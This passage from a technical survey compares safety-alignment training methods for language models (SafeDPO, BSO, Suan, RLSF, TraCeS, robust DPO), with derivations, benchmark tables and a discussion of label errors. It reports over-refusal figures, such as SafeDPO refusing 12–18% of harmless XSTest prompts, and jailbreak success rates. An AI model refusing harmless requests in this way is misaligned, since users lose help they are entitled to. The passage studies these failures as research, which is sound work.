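| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 3.9 | 85.5% | 94.1% | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% | 12.4% |

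SafeDPO is the safest in both columns, but it also refuses far more harmless prompts than any other method. The swap clearly matters. When Kim and colleagues removed the pairs with an unsafe winner instead of swapping them, the model was safe 49.8% of the time, barely better than supervised fine-tuning.

### Safety as matching a ratio

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, set out to derive SafeDPO's margin from the objective instead of adding it by hand. They start from the reward $R - Mu$, where $u$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. For the best policy $\pi^*$ under this reward, the implied gap between two responses is

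$$g_{\pi^*}(y_w,y_l) = \log \frac{P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{P(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)} - M(u_w-u_l).$$

The logarithm measures how strongly people prefer one response for helpfulness, and the other term is a correction for safety. Moving the correction to the left, reversing the signs and taking exponentials gives two ratios, one from people's comparisons and one from the policy and the safety labels:

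$$\rho_{\text{data}} = \frac{P(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}{P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \rho_\pi = e^{-g_\pi(y_w,y_l) - M(u_w-u_l)}.$$

The policy is optimal if the two ratios are equal for every pair, so BSO (Bregman Safety Optimization) minimises a Bregman divergence between them. For a convex function $h$, this divergence measures how far $h(\rho_{\text{data}})$ lies above the tangent to $h$ at $\rho_\pi$. It is zero only when the ratios are equal.

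Nobody observes $\rho_{\text{data}}$, but the average doesn't require it. Multiplying by $\rho_{\text{data}}$ turns an average over the observed pairs into an average over the same pairs in reverse order, and reversing a pair turns $\rho_\pi$ into $1/\rho_\pi$. Up to a constant, the loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h'(\rho_\pi)\,\rho_\pi - h(\rho_\pi) - h'(1/\rho_\pi)\big].$$

Each choice of $h$ gives a different training method with the same optimum. A logistic $h$ gives $\log(1+\rho_\pi)$, which is SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta = M$. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that SafeDPO is a special case and that its margin follows from the penalty on unsafe responses.

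The formulas match, but SafeDPO applies its formula to different data. On the original comparisons with $M = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, the loss is smallest when C is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, as likely as B, so the margin sets a finite target. SafeDPO uses swapped pairs in which B always wins, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. The swap already imposes an infinite penalty, and the margin affects only how strongly training widens the gap.

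Nguyen and colleagues train on swapped pairs too, because a large $M$ makes the gradients explode or vanish. The theorem about the optimum therefore applies to the loss they derive, which isn't quite the loss they use. In practice, BSO differs from SafeDPO in the weight it gives each pair. SafeDPO's weight levels off for pairs where the policy still strongly favours the unsafe response, while the weight under BSO's default $h$ keeps growing.

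They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B and scored them with released Safe RLHF reward and cost models. BSO beat Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and safety, though by less on the larger model. The method needs careful tuning. On the Qwen model, a penalty of 30 worked best, and safety fell at penalties of 40 and above. Letting the weights grow too fast made both helpfulness and safety collapse.

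### What can go wrong with fixed pairs

A DPO loss depends only on how likely the policy makes one response relative to another. In the locked-car example, a policy that starts by giving A, B and C a probability of one third each could move to 80% A, 19.9% B and 0.1% C. B would then be 199 times as likely as C, so the loss on that pair would be much lower, even though B would have become less likely. Here the probability that B and C lose goes to A, a refusal, but it could also go to a response that no annotator saw.

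Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, observed it in practice. As they fine-tuned Gemma-2 with DPO and SafeDPO, the probability of the preferred responses fell well below the reference model's. They trace the problem to three features of these methods:

- Training stops long before the optimum, so the form of the gradient matters more than the solution it would eventually reach. DPO gives a pair of very unlikely responses the same weight as a pair of likely ones.
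- The loss limits drift from the reference model only indirectly. Its minimum can differ from that of the KL penalty it replaces.
- Some of the guarantees assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. Usually other models did.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, find a similar problem in DPO's gradient. Once training has slightly raised the safe response's probability relative to the harmful one's, the gradient on both shrinks exponentially, so the safe response may never become very likely. They add that the loss doesn't penalise responses outside the data, and that an update can raise their probability by accident. SafeDPO's margin delays the shrinking but doesn't address the absolute probability of the safe response.

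Suan, the method of Cherednichenko and Klypa, starts from the gradient they want and works back to a loss. With $y^+$ as the preferred response and $y^-$ as the other, it is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y^+,\,y^-\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

The term with $\tau$ compares the current probabilities directly, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly get little weight. A positive $\tau$ weakens the push toward the preferred response, whereas SafeDPO's $\Delta$ strengthens it. The other term keeps each response's probability near its value under the reference model, which discourages lowering the probability of the preferred response.

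The experiments used eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the Alpaca demonstrations and then on the Safe RLHF data. OR-Bench is another set of harmless prompts that look harmful. AlpacaEval contains everyday instructions, and a judge model scored the responses to them from 1 to 5. The figures are averages over the eight models.

| Method | HarmBench attacks that succeed | XSTest prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused | AlpacaEval helpfulness |
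|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Cherednichenko and Klypa describe Suan's safety as superior, but SafeDPO allowed fewer successful attacks for every model on all four of their attack benchmarks. Some of that lead may come from SafeDPO's models writing worse text in general, which would make their instructions for crime worse too. Suan's advantage is that it avoids most of the over-refusal and keeps the quality of ordinary answers. It isn't a constrained method, though, because it doesn't measure cost or set a limit.

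### What each method needs

All of these methods require a reference model. The table lists what else they use.

| Method | Other models | Fresh responses from the policy | Can the developer set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward and cost models, two critics | Yes, at every step | Yes |
| Constrained DPO | Reward and cost models | Only to update $\lambda$ | Yes |
| One-shot dualization | Reward and cost models, or two language models | No, only the reference model's | Yes |
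| Iterative dualization | Reward and cost models | Yes, to update $\lambda$ | Yes |
| SACPO | Helpful model | No | No, only $\lambda$ |
| Primal–dual DPO, fixed $\lambda$ | Helpful model | No | No, only $\lambda$ |
| Primal–dual DPO, adjusted $\lambda$ | Helpful model, existing cost model | Only to update $\lambda$ | Yes |
| SafeDPO, BSO | None | No | No, the labels fix the boundary |
| Suan | None | No | No |

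The methods that save the most computation never check the policy's own output. A developer who uses SafeDPO can't set a target violation rate, such as 5% or 1%, and can make the boundary stricter only by changing what counts as unsafe and relabeling the data.

### Where the results conflict

The helpfulness ranking of Safe RLHF and SafeDPO depends on which reward model is used as the judge. With the one used in the SafeDPO table above, the two are about equally helpful. When Kim and colleagues switched to the first-round reward model of Dai and colleagues, Safe RLHF scored 10 and SafeDPO 1.3. They attribute this gap to overoptimisation, because Safe RLHF had trained against a reward model almost identical to that judge. Their explanation is convincing because Safe RLHF's lead disappeared under every other judge they tried.

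It also weakens one of Du and colleagues' results, because they used the first-round models as judges for their main comparison on Alpaca-7B. Beaver-v3 came first on the Safe RLHF test prompts, ahead of primal–dual DPO, P-SACPO and SafeDPO. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, primal–dual DPO came first. Primal–dual DPO's lead over SafeDPO is harder to dismiss, since neither method had trained against those judges. But SafeDPO scores unusually low on helpfulness with the first-round reward model, and the gap might be smaller with a different one.

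Huang and colleagues found that one-shot dualization did well with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Kim and colleagues retrained it with the public code and found that the MoCAN variant was safe only 40% to 50% of the time at all four multipliers they tried, about the same as supervised fine-tuning. The PeCAN variant was safe 91% of the time at its highest multiplier, but its helpfulness score was just 0.6. The base model and training data were the same as in the original work, so the difference must come from the judge or the details of training.

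People saw less difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF than the automatic judges did. Five annotators rated two responses to each of 100 questions, and judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's to be safe. They found about half of each method's responses helpful, compared with 87% for supervised fine-tuning, which GPT-4 had rated the least helpful method. The instructions explain much of this disagreement, since the annotators had to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, whereas GPT-4 tends to mark a harmful answer as unhelpful even when it does what the user asked.

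Studies also disagree about SafeDPO's effect on ordinary answers. Kim and colleagues, who developed it, found that models of up to 13 billion parameters stayed helpful on prompts from the safety dataset. Cherednichenko and Klypa tested everyday instructions instead and found a large loss of quality. They also trained small added sets of weights on compressed models, at 200 times Kim and colleagues' learning rate. Higher rates are normal for that kind of training, but part of the loss may still come from these settings. Both studies found over-refusal, with SafeDPO refusing 12.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts in Kim and colleagues' test and 17.7% of a subset of them in Cherednichenko and Klypa's.

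## Finding which part of a response broke the constraint

Most of the training methods so far, with or without reinforcement learning, learn from judgments of whole responses. One judgment can cover hundreds of words, many of them harmless. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) assembled about 12,800 harmful responses, averaging 21 sentences and 416 words. A language model that checked each sentence marked only 46% of the sentences as harmful.

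Suppose response C in the locked-car example has four sentences:

1. It sympathises with the user.
2. It suggests calling a locksmith.
3. It gives instructions that a thief could use.
4. It advises keeping a spare key.

An annotator marks a whole response unsafe, even if only its third sentence is unsafe. Training should make that sentence less likely without discouraging harmless parts of the response, such as a mention of locksmiths. Other responses are even harder to learn from because their sentences are harmful only in combination.

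### Spreading the blame back from the last token

Safe RLHF puts the whole cost on the last token. The critic, which predicts the final cost from a partly written response, then has to work out which earlier tokens raised it. In the simplest version, a token's cost advantage is the change in the prediction when the policy adds that token:

$$\hat A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$ and the actual cost replaces the prediction at the end. The changes add up to the difference between the actual cost and the initial prediction. Here that is 2 − (−0.33) = 2.33. The table treats each sentence as one step and compares an accurate critic with one that always predicts the average.

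| Sentence | Prediction afterwards, accurate critic | Blame | Prediction afterwards, constant critic | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sympathy | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 2: locksmith | −1 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 3: instructions | 2 | 3 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 4: spare key | 2 (actual) | 0 | 2 (actual) | 2.33 |

The accurate critic assigns the blame to sentence 3 and some credit to sentence 2. The constant critic assigns all the blame to the advice about a spare key.

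To rely less on the critic, one can give each token the final cost minus the prediction made just before it. With the constant critic, all four sentences get 2.33. But each token's signal then also includes the random variation in everything written after it. PPO usually blends the two versions, discounting later changes by a factor such as 0.95 per token. With a constant critic and a 100-token response, the first token would get 0.6% of the blame that the last one gets.

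The signal is noisy because the critic has only one number per response to learn from, and the policy keeps changing while it learns. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) observes that an agent needs many attempts to learn the subtle effects of its actions when the cost comes only at the end. *TokenRatio* (2026) makes a similar point about training language models on comparisons, where a small early error can affect everything after it even as the score for whole responses improves. The noise averages out over many responses, and Safe RLHF works despite it, but a finer signal could make training faster or more precise.

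### Giving every step the label of the whole

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learn a cost for each step. They built their method, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), for simulated robots and cars. An evaluator watches a trajectory (the record of one episode) and marks it unsafe if any step is unsafe. For long episodes, the evaluator can mark shorter segments.

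If step $t$ is safe with probability $p_t$, the segment is safe with probability $\prod_t p_t$, so the natural loss for an unsafe segment is $-\log(1 - \prod_t p_t)$. But the product approaches zero as segments get longer. Even if every step is 99% likely to be safe, a 1,000-step segment has a 0.00004 probability of being safe. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

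They replace $1 - \prod_t p_t$ with $\prod_t (1 - p_t)$, which gives the surrogate loss

$$L_{\text{sur}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y \sum_t \log p_t + (1-y) \sum_t \log(1-p_t)\Big],$$

with $y = 1$ for a safe segment and $y = 0$ for an unsafe one. This is ordinary classification in which every step inherits its segment's label. For response C, all four sentences count as unsafe. Three of those labels are wrong, but similar sentences also appear in safe responses. The best estimate for a step is the share of its appearances that are in safe segments, and the step gets a cost of 1 if that share is below half. The counts below are invented.

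| Sentence | In safe responses | In unsafe responses | Estimated probability of being safe | Inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a locksmith | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gives instructions fit for theft | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how car locks work | 20 | 30 | 0.4 | 1 |

In the last row, the harmless explanation is wrongly marked unsafe because it often accompanies something unsafe. All the mistakes are of this kind, because an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment. The inferred cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, so a policy that keeps the inferred cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. This guarantee assumes that the evaluator makes no errors, that the feedback covers every possible step and that the network finds the ideal solution.

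Chirra and colleagues also prove that the surrogate is an upper bound on the natural loss, but this is a weak argument for using it, and the argument from counting is better. If the network gave the sentences of response C the correct probabilities of 1, 1, 0 and 1, the natural loss would be zero but the surrogate would be infinite.

To reduce labeling, RLSF collects feedback only on novel trajectories, which are those with enough states unlike any the evaluator has already seen. The number of feedback requests therefore falls as training goes on. With a budget of about 2,000 trajectories, selecting by novelty worked better than selecting at random or selecting the trajectories for which the cost model's predictions were least certain.

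A script with access to the true cost acted as the evaluator. On Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot must walk without exceeding a speed limit, about 4,200 labels for whole episodes were enough to cut violations to 0.05% of steps. The policy earned 94% as much reward as the best run trained on the true cost. On Car Circle, where the overestimation was worse, it earned only 65% as much.

Whole-episode labels failed on harder tasks. Where robots touched small obstacles only briefly, the inferred cost was far too high, so Chirra and colleagues had to label every step. They did the same for the driving tasks, because an untrained policy drove so unsafely that every long segment would have been marked unsafe. Overestimates can also persist, because a policy that avoids a harmless action gets no feedback to correct that action's estimated cost.

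### Credits that multiply

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, learn from labels that say whether a violation has happened by a given point. A recurrent network reads the steps in order and keeps a summary of what came before. It gives each step a credit, $k_t$, between 0 and 1. The credits multiply to the probability that no violation has occurred yet:

$$P(\text{no violation by step } t) = k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_t.$$

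Training fits these products to the labels. The cost of a step is $-\log k_t$. For response C, the network might produce the following.

| Sentence | Credit | Probability of no violation so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sympathy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2: locksmith | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 3: instructions | 0.05 | 0.049 | 3.00 |
| 4: spare key | 0.98 | 0.048 | 0.02 |

Sentence 4 gets almost no blame, even though the response is almost certainly unsafe by then, because its blame reflects only the further drop in the probability that the response is safe.

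A single label for the finished response can't determine these credits, because swapping the credits of sentences 1 and 3 would leave the product at 0.048. The network has to separate them by comparing other responses, as RLSF does, or by using extra labels for partial responses. If annotators mark the text safe up to sentence 2 and unsafe up to sentence 3, they locate the violation in sentence 3.

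The policy must produce acceptable trajectories with probability at least $d$. Low and colleagues set $d$ to 0.9, which limits the violation rate to 10%. The developer doesn't need a cost function or a cost threshold, because the labels already define what is acceptable.

### How far the substitute limit is from the real one

Standard constrained training needs costs that add up, whereas credits multiply. Low and colleagues therefore take logarithms. If $p$ is the estimated probability that a trajectory contains no violation, Jensen's inequality gives $\log \mathbb{E}[p] \ge \mathbb{E}[\log p]$, so it is enough to require

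$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\log k_t\Big] \le -\log d.$$

With $d = 0.9$, the total cost may average at most 0.105. If the estimates are accurate, any policy that meets this limit also meets the original one. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is at most $\mathrm{Var}(p)/(2\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest value that $p$ can take. The method lets each log-credit go as low as −7, so with four steps $\epsilon$ could be $e^{-28}$, which would make the bound too large to be useful. Low and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is a worst-case figure and point out that the error makes the limit stricter than necessary.

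The actual gap can matter too. Suppose 95% of responses have $p = 1$ and the rest have $p = 0.048$, like response C. The average probability is 0.95, which is above 0.9, but the average cost is 0.15, which breaks the substitute limit. To meet that limit, at most 3.5% of responses could be like C. If a more confident estimator gave them $p = 0.001$, at most 1.5% could be. A better estimator therefore makes the limit stricter than the 10% the developer asked for, unless the policy almost entirely stops producing violations.

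Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with a hidden limit of 25 on the true cost. The table shows how many tasks had an average cost within that limit.

| Method | What it receives | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned multiplier | True cost and limit | 7 of 12 |
| RLSF | Labels and limit | 7 of 8 |
| Simple network that guesses both cost and limit | Labels | 5 of 12 |
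| TraCeS | Labels | 12 of 12 |

TraCeS also earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks they shared. RLSF often stayed far below the limit, as expected given its overestimation. On the other two tasks, RLSF had a higher reward and a lower cost, but it used more labels.

These are good results for a method that gets so little information, but the labels were more frequent than the paper's title suggests, with the simulator supplying one every 5 or 20 steps. With one label at the end of each episode, the policy exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks tested, and by a factor of two on one of them. The tables also report average cost instead of the share of acceptable episodes, so they don't show whether the policies reached the 90% target.

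In a small test with a human annotator, a simulated robot had to stay upright. Each method got 100 labelled trajectories per run. TraCeS avoided falls in 67% of the evaluation episodes, RLSF in 50% and the simple network in 33%. Each figure comes from only 30 episodes.

### What carries over to text

A robot can return to an earlier position, but a language model's state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so two responses that differ in their first word never share a state again. If we applied RLSF's counting argument strictly, each state would appear in only one response and keep that response's label. The sentence counts above avoid this by ignoring context. A network could learn to do the same, and would then tend to assign a high cost to alarming words wherever they appear. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that even the Safe RLHF cost model, which scores whole responses, penalises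 certain terms heavily whatever their context.

Rules against combinations of actions are the other difficulty. Dong and colleagues give the example of a rule against driving after drinking wine, which neither action breaks alone. A cost computed for each sentence separately can't express such a rule. TraCeS can, because its network takes earlier steps into account, but the probability may drop only at the sentence that completes the combination. Dong and colleagues spread the cost over earlier steps as well. Their network compares each step with a written statement of the rule, gives more weight to steps that match it closely, and learns step costs that add up to the predicted total. In simulated navigation tasks, their agents broke rules up to four times less often than agents trained on the true cost, which was assigned only at the moment of violation.

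*TraCeS* is also meant for violations that nothing can undo, such as a crash. Instructions for theft fit this assumption, since a disclaimer afterwards doesn't remove them. But a paragraph of false medical advice becomes harmless if the next sentence explains that these are common myths. *TraCeS* can't represent that correction, because its probability of no violation can only fall as the text gets longer.

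Assigning costs to parts of a response can change the constraint as well as the training signal. If the costs of the parts add up to the cost of the whole response, the best policy stays the same and only the noise in the signal changes. RLSF instead counts unsafe steps, so a long harmful answer would get a higher cost than a short one that does equal damage.

### Sentence and token labels for language models

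To get labels for individual words, Li, Sheng and colleagues had a language model judge whether each sentence was harmful. They then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, and everything else as harmless. This method is crude, and they acknowledge that it misses subtler kinds of harm. They had also tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing the word probabilities of an uncensored model with those of its safety-trained version, but neither gave reasonable labels. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses a similar comparison of probabilities to find the tokens that a safety-trained model relies on to stay safe.

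Li, Sheng and colleagues kept a response only if its label agreed with the labels of its sentences. A response labeled harmful had to contain at least one sentence labeled harmful, and one labeled harmless could not contain any.

| Response label | Collected | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14,064 | 12,837 | 9% |
| Harmless | 29,564 | 16,245 | 45% |

If this rule explains all the losses, nearly half of the harmless responses had a sentence that looked harmful by itself, and about one harmful response in eleven had no harmful sentence. Some of these will be labelling errors. But the rule also removes every case where harm depends on how the parts fit together, so the dataset can't show how well word labels handle such cases.

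A monitor trained on the dataset reads the prompt and then the response as the model writes it, and can stop the model once it has flagged enough words. It classified more than 95% of responses correctly. For harmful responses, it did so after reading an average of 18% of the text. Harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the responses, so the monitor may often have predicted harm from the prompt and the opening words before reaching the harmful part. The prompt could have helped because 99% of the harmful responses answered a harmful prompt, compared with 37% of the harmless ones.

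Li, Sheng and colleagues also used the monitor's scores in DPO. They weighted each token's log-probability ratio in the rejected response by its harm score, so training mainly lowers the probability of the harmful words. They fine-tuned an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-4.1 scored the results out of 10. Harmlessness averaged 5.9 across five kinds of harm, compared with 4.9 for ordinary DPO. Helpfulness was slightly lower, at 5.4 compared with 5.6. They call the experiment preliminary, and it has no control with scrambled scores, so the gain could come from weaker pressure on the whole rejected response rather than from identifying the harmful words.

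Other methods get the finer signal elsewhere:

- *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) masks part of the gradient, so that safety training concentrates on the key segments of a response.
- *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) rewards segments that are complete in meaning, as a compromise between late feedback on whole responses and unreliable feedback on single tokens.
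- Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, choose tokens by the policy's own confidence, because they doubt that extra models and AI annotators are reliable or practical at scale.
- *TLRS-DPO* (2026) adds risk scores for tokens to DPO and includes PKU-SafeRLHF among its test data.

According to *GAW-PO* (2026), researchers have tested most token-level methods either with language models as judges or in a single domain. These tests are weak evidence of safety, especially when a language model also supplied the labels.

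People could provide finer labels with little extra effort by marking the first sentence that makes a response unsafe. Where harm can't be undone, this mark gives a label for every prefix, which is the kind of feedback TraCeS uses. How much it would help probably depends on the kind of harm. When Low and colleagues reduced the labels from one every 20 steps to one every 100, a four-legged robot's policy stayed within its safety limit and earned more reward, but the Walker2d policy earned 17% less reward and exceeded its safety limit on average.

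## Wrong labels and contested labels

Every method so far assumes that the safety labels are correct, but some labels are wrong. In BeaverTails, an annotator marked a response unsafe even though it only told the user that nobody can legally hack Amazon for free books. A careful second reader would correct this label. Another annotator marked a response safe even though it recommends tools for picking a lock. Careful readers could disagree about that label even after long consideration, since locksmiths and burglars use the same tools.

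Mistakes and disagreements look alike in the data. BeaverTails annotators agreed on about 82% of safety labels. Two people who each mislabel 10% of responses at random would agree at that rate, but so would two careful people who hold different views on 18% of the responses. The difference matters because the usual way to correct mistakes is to ask more people and take the majority label, which ignores the minority's view when people disagree.

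### How many labels are wrong

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, estimated error rates without anyone rereading the data. Their method converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then finds the two other texts closest to it in meaning. It assumes all three have the same true label, so any difference between their labels must come from a mistake.

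Let $m$ be the share of unsafe responses that annotators mark safe, $f$ the share of safe responses that they mark unsafe, and $r$ the share of responses that are truly unsafe. The chance that $k$ similar responses all have an unsafe label is then

$$P_k = r(1-m)^k + (1-r)f^k.$$

Counting how often this happens for $k = 1$, 2 and 3 gives three equations for the three unknowns. Swapping the two classes would fit the counts equally well, so one must also assume that labels are right more often than wrong. The method then flags the labels that agree least with their neighbours and uses the estimated error rates to decide how many to flag.

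| Dataset | Labels flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments (online comments), seven kinds of toxicity | 2.2% to 5.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.5% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% |
| Anthropic red-team conversations | 12.4% |
| Anthropic harmlessness comparisons | 15.1% |

The last figure mostly reflects how the labels were made, rather than mistakes by the annotators. The annotators had only picked the less harmful of two conversations, and Zhu and colleagues then labeled that one safe and the other unsafe. When they kept the conversations in pairs, the method flagged 5.4%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in PKU-SafeRLHF, where GPT-4o-mini judged 82% of the preferred responses unsafe. The safer of two responses can still be harmful, so a developer who treats comparisons as safety labels introduces errors even when the annotators chose correctly.

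Datasets can also differ in how they define "unsafe". BeaverTails counts a refusal of a harmful request as safe, while many other datasets count the harmful request itself as unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked BeaverTails labels against a different safety policy and traced most of the changed verdicts to such differences in definition.

The flagged shares are probably too low for BeaverTails. Zhu and colleagues estimated that its annotators marked 15.4% of safe responses unsafe and 11.1% of unsafe ones safe, which would make between 11% and 15% of all labels wrong. A person who reread a sample with the help of ChatGPT's explanations also found about 11% wrong. Their method's corrections reduced this to about 4%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio.

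The method is less reliable for single labels than for overall rates. People reread 1,000 comments from Civil Comments that the method had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They disagreed with the original label on 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the others. Zhu and colleagues report that the method found 69% of the errors, but half the comments in this sample were flagged, compared with only about 5% of the dataset. Across the whole dataset, the flags would cover only about 10% of the labels these readers would change.

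Many of those 189 comments may not be mistakes. The audit counted a comment as toxic if 30% of its raters had called it toxic, so a single careful reader would often disagree. Some of the method's corrections to BeaverTails are also odd. It relabelled the lock-picking response as unsafe but instructions for siphoning petrol as safe.

### How errors move the boundary

Let $p$ be the chance that careful annotators would call a particular response unsafe. With errors, the chance that it gets an unsafe label is

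$$q = (1-m)p + f(1-p).$$

A cost model trained on these labels learns the log-odds of $q$ instead of $p$. Its zero falls where $q = 1/2$, which means

$$p = \frac{1/2 - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

If $m = f$, this equals 1/2 and the boundary is in the right place. If annotators miss 20% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, it equals $0.45/0.75 = 0.6$. Responses that careful people would call unsafe 50% to 60% of the time then get a negative cost and are classified as safe.

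Labeling errors also shrink the costs. In the locked-car example, suppose each response's usual cost is the log-odds that careful people call it unsafe. The table shows what a cost model would learn from the label terms alone, and how often the best policy would give C under an average-cost limit of zero with $\beta = 1$.

| Errors in the labels | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | How often the policy gives C |
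|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −1 | 2 | 37% |
| 10% in each direction | −1.42 | −0.78 | 1.42 | 38% |
| 20% of unsafe missed, 5% of safe flagged | −1.82 | −1.09 | 0.90 | 57% |
| The rates estimated for BeaverTails | −1.14 | −0.61 | 1.40 | 33% |

Symmetric errors do little harm here because they shrink all the costs by similar proportions, and the multiplier rises to compensate. Missed violations do much more harm. The policy in the third row meets the limit on its learned cost, but its average cost under correct labels is 0.65.

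If the BeaverTails estimates are right, errors in that dataset make the constraint slightly stricter. One reason may be that a risk in any category makes a response unsafe. An annotator who wrongly ticks each of the 14 categories 1% of the time would mark about 13% of safe responses unsafe.

False alarms also limit how low a cost can go. If $f = 0.05$, even a response that is certainly safe gets an unsafe label 5% of the time, so the label terms alone can't push its cost below −2.94. That isn't low enough to meet the −3 threshold that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds. Real cost models produce lower values, partly because they also learn from comparisons, but those values don't give the odds of an unsafe label.

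This derivation assumes that $m$ and $f$ are the same for every response. Annotators probably miss subtle harm more often than blatant harm, so the boundary may move much further for medical advice than for insults.

### Training on labels that contain mistakes

If $m$ and $f$ are known, one can build them into the loss. For an unsafe label, the term $-\log\sigma(C)$ becomes

$$-\log\big[(1-m)\,\sigma(C) + f\,\sigma(-C)\big],$$

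and the term for a safe label changes in the same way. The cost model now predicts what error-prone annotators will write, while $C$ itself goes back to being the log-odds of $p$. A cruder fix leaves the model alone and moves the boundary. With $m = 0.20$ and $f = 0.05$, a response with $p = 1/2$ has a learned cost of −0.30, so the developer can treat everything above −0.30 as unsafe.

Both fixes require knowing the two error rates separately. A developer who assumes the rates are equal will rescale the costs but leave the boundary at 0.6. The most direct way to measure the rates is to have careful people reread a random sample of responses. If 200 of those responses are truly unsafe, an estimate of $m$ near 0.20 is accurate to within about 0.06.

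Relabelling avoids having to know the rates, but somebody has to decide which new labels to trust. For *Protect* (2025), a language model explained and relabelled each example, and the researchers checked samples of its changes. For *ATBench* (2026), a test set of actions by AI agents, two people reviewed every item and a third settled their disagreements. They changed only five safe or unsafe verdicts but 165 finer labels, such as the source of the risk. Reviewing every item is expensive for larger datasets. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ten judgements for every comment in Civil Comments would cost about two million dollars.

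Automatic relabelling brings modest gains. Classifiers trained on the cleaned versions of BeaverTails and Safe RLHF were 4 to 5 points more accurate than those trained on the original versions, but each was tested on labels from the same version it was trained on. On test examples where the original and cleaned labels agreed, the gain was 0.4 to 1.1 points. A newer method, the label-swap audit, looks more precise. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that at least 93% of the labels it counted as errors were wrong, and that removing them raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average. Those tests did not use safety data, where it is harder to define a wrong label.

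Comparisons contain mistakes too. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, consider annotators who pick the wrong response with probability $\varepsilon$. If $L(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, their loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random errors, the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on correct data. Robust DPO subtracts a weighted loss for the flipped label from a weighted loss for the given label, while an older variant, conservative DPO, adds the two. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2 and 10% of comparisons are wrong. With plenty of data, ordinary DPO learns a gap of 1.42, conservative DPO 1.07 and robust DPO 2. Conservative DPO therefore makes the bias worse, but it stops training from widening the gap forever on a pair that appears only once, which robust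 DPO does not. On a wrong comparison, robust DPO also pushes harder in the wrong direction than ordinary DPO does.

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the error rate $\varepsilon$ is known and the same for all pairs, though in practice they tune it. Under their theory, the data needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is about 1.6 for a 10% error rate and 25 for a 40% rate. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons with Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for the conservative version. The win rate measures overall quality, so it doesn't show whether the model became safer.

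In practice, labeling errors are more likely on some pairs than others, because long or confusing responses are harder to compare. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts a separate error probability for each pair, based on the lengths of the responses, how improbable they are under the model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. A pair with a predicted error probability of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% the update reverses to favor the response labeled as worse.

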